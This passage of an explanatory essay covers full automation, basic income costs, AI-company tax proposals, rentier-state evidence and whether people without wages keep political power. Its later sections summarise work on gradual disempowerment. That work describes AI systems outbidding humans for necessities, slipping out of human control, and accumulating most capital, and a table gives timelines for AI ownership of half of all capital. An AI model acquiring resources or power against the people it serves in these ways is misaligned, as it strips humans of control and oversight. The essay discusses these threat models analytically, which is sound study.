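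Growiec and colleagues conclude that basic income experiments generally reduce work only slightly and bring some gains in well-being. But the money came from outside, so participants did not pay the taxes that a national programme would require. Giving every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, about two-thirds of federal revenue. Under full automation, the effect on work would no longer matter, and the cost would depend mainly on how well governments could tax capital or consumption.

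### Proposals and laws by late 2026

No country had a permanent universal basic income by September 2026, according to Growiec and colleagues. The heads of some AI companies have asked for higher taxes, though these proposals don't bind the companies to anything. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in 2025 that the answer would involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". He has suggested a 3 percent tax on AI companies' revenue from their models. If that revenue were $100 billion a year, the tax would raise $3 billion, or about $11 per American adult. In 2026 OpenAI suggested that governments rely more on taxing capital, for example through higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest people.

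The US government has taken some small steps towards shared ownership. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised. A law passed a month earlier gives every American child born between 2025 and 2028 an account with $1,000 invested in American shares. At a return of 5 percent a year, that becomes about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. At 30 percent, which full automation might bring, it becomes about $112,000.

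These steps are tiny compared with the 56 percent tax or the equivalent public ownership that would undo a Gini of 0.95. But tax systems have changed greatly before. Weinzierl's *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025) lists the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax of the early twentieth and the later spread of value-added taxes. Each was a response to a major economic change, and some came late. Waiting would be more harmful this time if wages collapsed within a few years, as they do in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario.

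## Whether people without wages would keep political power

Taxes and public funds can limit inequality only if a government chooses to use them. Today most people can press for that by voting and by withholding things that powerful people need, such as their work, taxes and military service. Full automation might leave them only the vote, and researchers disagree about how much influence it would then give them.

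### Why the rich gave the poor the vote

In the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who ran Western governments gave the vote to poorer men, who then taxed them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the wealthy did this to prevent revolution. Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, though the First World War accounts for part of the rise. The Gini coefficient in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

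The rulers could have offered money instead, but they would have had no reason to keep paying once the danger had passed. Suppose redistribution would add $5 a day to a poor worker's income, and a revolution only $3, because the fighting would destroy so much. If workers can threaten revolt in one year out of ten, rulers will pay only in that year, so the payments will average 50 cents a day. Workers will then gain more by revolting while they can, unless they get the vote and with it $5 every day. If they can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, payments averaging $4 a day will satisfy them, and the rulers can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, got a welfare state early.

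If workers could never threaten revolt, the rulers in this model would pay nothing, which is the fear about AI. But the model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away, so people who already had it would be safe. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* drops this assumption and lets the rich mount a coup. Democracy costs the rich more in a very unequal society, so it is less likely to last there.

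There is fairly good evidence that the threat of revolution leads governments to widen the vote. Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the world, unite!*, studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments tended to do so after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Elites may still misjudge the danger. In the laboratory experiment *Does the threat of overthrow discipline the elites?*, high-status players could give money to the others to avoid losing their position, but on average the threat did not make them share more.

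### When the state no longer needs its people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are more concerned with governments' and companies' everyday dependence on people's work than with revolution. A government that taxes wages collects more when its people are educated and healthy, so it builds schools and hospitals. A company that needs rare skills pays well for them. If AI did the work, neither would earn anything by investing in people. Drago and Laine accept that parents might still want a human teacher, but this would not give the government a reason to fund the school. They also think a state that taxed its AI companies to support its citizens could fall behind rival states that didn't.

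*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to soldiers, police and officials. Rulers can't treat a population too badly while their army comes from it, because soldiers may refuse orders. Automated weapons would not refuse, and AI surveillance could detect a protest before it started. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them and to draft laws that few people could follow. Nobody would need to plan any of this, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that didn't. The winning companies could then spend their profits on lobbying, as tobacco companies did for decades.

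Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on shares or public payments but have little influence. In the worse one, they can't afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Changes in weapons have shifted power before. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research on bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. If a few people controlled armed robots, military power would be concentrated as it was with bronze.

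These forecasts have critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who were losing their jobs might interrupt that progress. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, accepts that AIs may come to control much of the economy, but says people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

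### What oil states show

Some governments already get most of their money without needing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them get that money from oil. Drago and Laine expect AI income to have similar effects, because a few companies and governments would control it.

In a review of the research, Ross (2015) concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Its effect on democracy in general is less clear. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that countries with more oil tend to be less democratic, but that the link varies a good deal with region and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on democracy or civil liberties.

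Oil states also differ widely in how they treat the poor. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they see a threat to their power. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers would keep sharing it if AI let them suppress revolts easily.

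When Norway found oil in the 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Countries that are already democratic usually seem to stay that way after finding oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies, but discouraging for the many countries that would still be ruled by autocrats when AGI arrives.

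Norway's government still depends on taxing its people, though. Oil provides about 30 percent of its revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians pay high taxes on their wages. Alaska is closer to a democracy that doesn't depend on taxing wages, because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and relied largely on oil. It has stayed democratic, as part of a larger democracy. But in 2016, when oil prices were low, its governor halved the yearly payment to residents, from about $2,050 to about $1,020, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

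The comparison may also understate the risk. An oil state needs people to run its army and ministries, and its rulers know the oil may run out.

### Could a democracy be built to last?

Trammell and Patel think people could keep control of the state after their work lost its value. They expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, but these incentives would no longer matter under full automation. People also tend to think income from capital, especially inherited capital, is less deserved than wages, so a government could equalise it without seeming to threaten other personal rights.

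This argument is stronger on politics than on economics. A majority might be more willing to vote for high taxes on capital, but those taxes would slow growth more than such taxes do now.

They also respond to the claim that power follows economic usefulness. People can have power because others need them or because they can do damage, and AI might spread the ability to do damage widely. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him. They don't recommend this, but hope people could design a system that gives everyone enough power to demand a say but not enough to wreck the world. They compare this to exercise, which people used to get from their work and now get at the gym.

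Kulveit replied that a virus endangers people but does little harm to a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, every free human being would be a danger to the state, which would then have a reason to confine people or reduce their number. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this convincing. The threat would also fail to protect an ordinary peaceful voter, because a power to destroy belongs to whoever is most willing to use it. The threat is the weakest part of Trammell and Patel's case, and they don't describe a safer alternative in any detail.

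Mowshowitz writes that without leverage, people who own nothing would live on charity from a government or rich individuals. If a small group took control, he would expect it to redistribute something but do little about inequality. Preventing poverty would be cheap, since paying everyone $3 a day would take only about half a percent of the world's income if output grew tenfold. But Equatorial Guinea shows that rulers don't always prevent poverty when they can afford to.

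### How governments have responded to voters so far

According to a standard economic theory, voters with below-average incomes, who are a majority in most democracies, should want more redistribution as inequality grows. The evidence is mixed. VoxEU's *Can democracy help inequality*, by Acemoglu, Robinson, Restrepo and others, estimates that becoming a democracy raises tax revenue as a share of output by about 16 percent in the long run, for example from 20 to 23 percent. Yet *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds no uniform fall in inequality. Some of the extra revenue goes to groups other than the poor, and new opportunities can widen gaps in pay.

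Democracies can act fast when many people lose their income at once. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a package that included $1,200 for most adults and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. Two later rounds brought the total to $3,200 per adult. In 2021 Congress also paid most parents a monthly sum for each child, and the child poverty rate, counting benefits, fell to 5.2 percent. Congress then let the payments lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022.

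The pandemic is an imperfect guide, because people expected workers to return to their jobs. Places that lose jobs slowly get less help. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in American areas that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007, government payments to residents rose but replaced only a small part of the lost income. If wages collapsed within three years, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, governments might respond as they did in 2020. They would find it easier to ignore a slow decline that moved from one occupation to the next.

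Wealth may also matter more than votes. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions that American pollsters had asked between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for what affluent people and business groups wanted, they found that the typical voter's wishes made almost no difference to what the government did. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the middle class and the affluent clearly disagreed on only 185 of these questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53 percent of those. Both studies define the affluent as people around the top tenth of incomes. Neither measures the influence of billionaires, which is more relevant to a world where a few people own the machines.

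### Would today's owners keep what they own?

The forecast that today's rich will own the wealth of the future depends on property law surviving. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it odd to suppose that AI could do everything yet still obey human owners under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If they kept control, he expects abundance to change how people think about property.

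Governments have rewritten property rights before. After 1946, Japan, under American occupation, made landlords sell more than a third of the country's farmland, and inflation soon made the compensation almost worthless. A democracy that redistributed robot factories in the same way would end up far more equal than Trammell and Patel forecast, but a dictator could seize the factories and keep them.

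Kulveit expects AI systems to end up owning most capital themselves. He relies partly on Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and the fastest-growing firms were new ones that could expand with little outside money. Crafts measured a fall in landowners' share of British income, which fits this account. Human investors might miss new kinds of capital in the same way, especially if AI systems understood that capital better than they did.

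AI systems can't own property in their own names now, but they could come to control companies or trusts, and some writers want to give them property rights so that they have a stake in the law. By Trammell and Patel's own reasoning, whoever saves most and invests best eventually owns nearly everything. An AI with no need to consume could outdo any family. The table shows how long AI systems would take to own half of all capital:

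| How much faster their capital grows each year | Starting with 0.1% of all capital | Starting with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 138 years | 92 years |
| 10 percentage points | 69 years | 46 years |
| 20 percentage points | 35 years | 23 years |

Commenters on Millidge's essay raised two good objections. Many heirs of the European nobility are still rich, so losing dominance need not mean poverty. And the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were working for themselves, whereas owners would keep the gains from AI systems that reliably served them. So the disagreement is mostly about whether people can control advanced AI, which economics can't settle. If they can't, owning shares would protect people no better than having a vote.

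### What to look for now

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on company profits made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. In the United States, taxes on people's incomes and wages supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 and taxes on company profits about 11 percent, so the government's income still depends on people having jobs. Revenue from company taxes fell in 2025, even though profits rose.

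Tax laws also do not always follow public opinion. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 63 percent of Americans wanted higher taxes on large businesses and 58 percent wanted them on household incomes above $400,000. That July, Congress made most of the 2017 tax cuts permanent and cut health and food programmes for the poor. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cost households in the poorest tenth an average of about $1,200 a year and give those in the richest tenth about $13,600. In California, campaigners proposed a tax on billionaires' wealth for 2026. The governor opposed it, and Mowshowitz reported in January that a prediction market gave it a 19 percent chance of raising more than $1 billion.

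The AI industry now spends heavily on elections, so far mostly to influence regulation. Investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The industry has not always got its way. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that large technology companies backed and that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. But five months later President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
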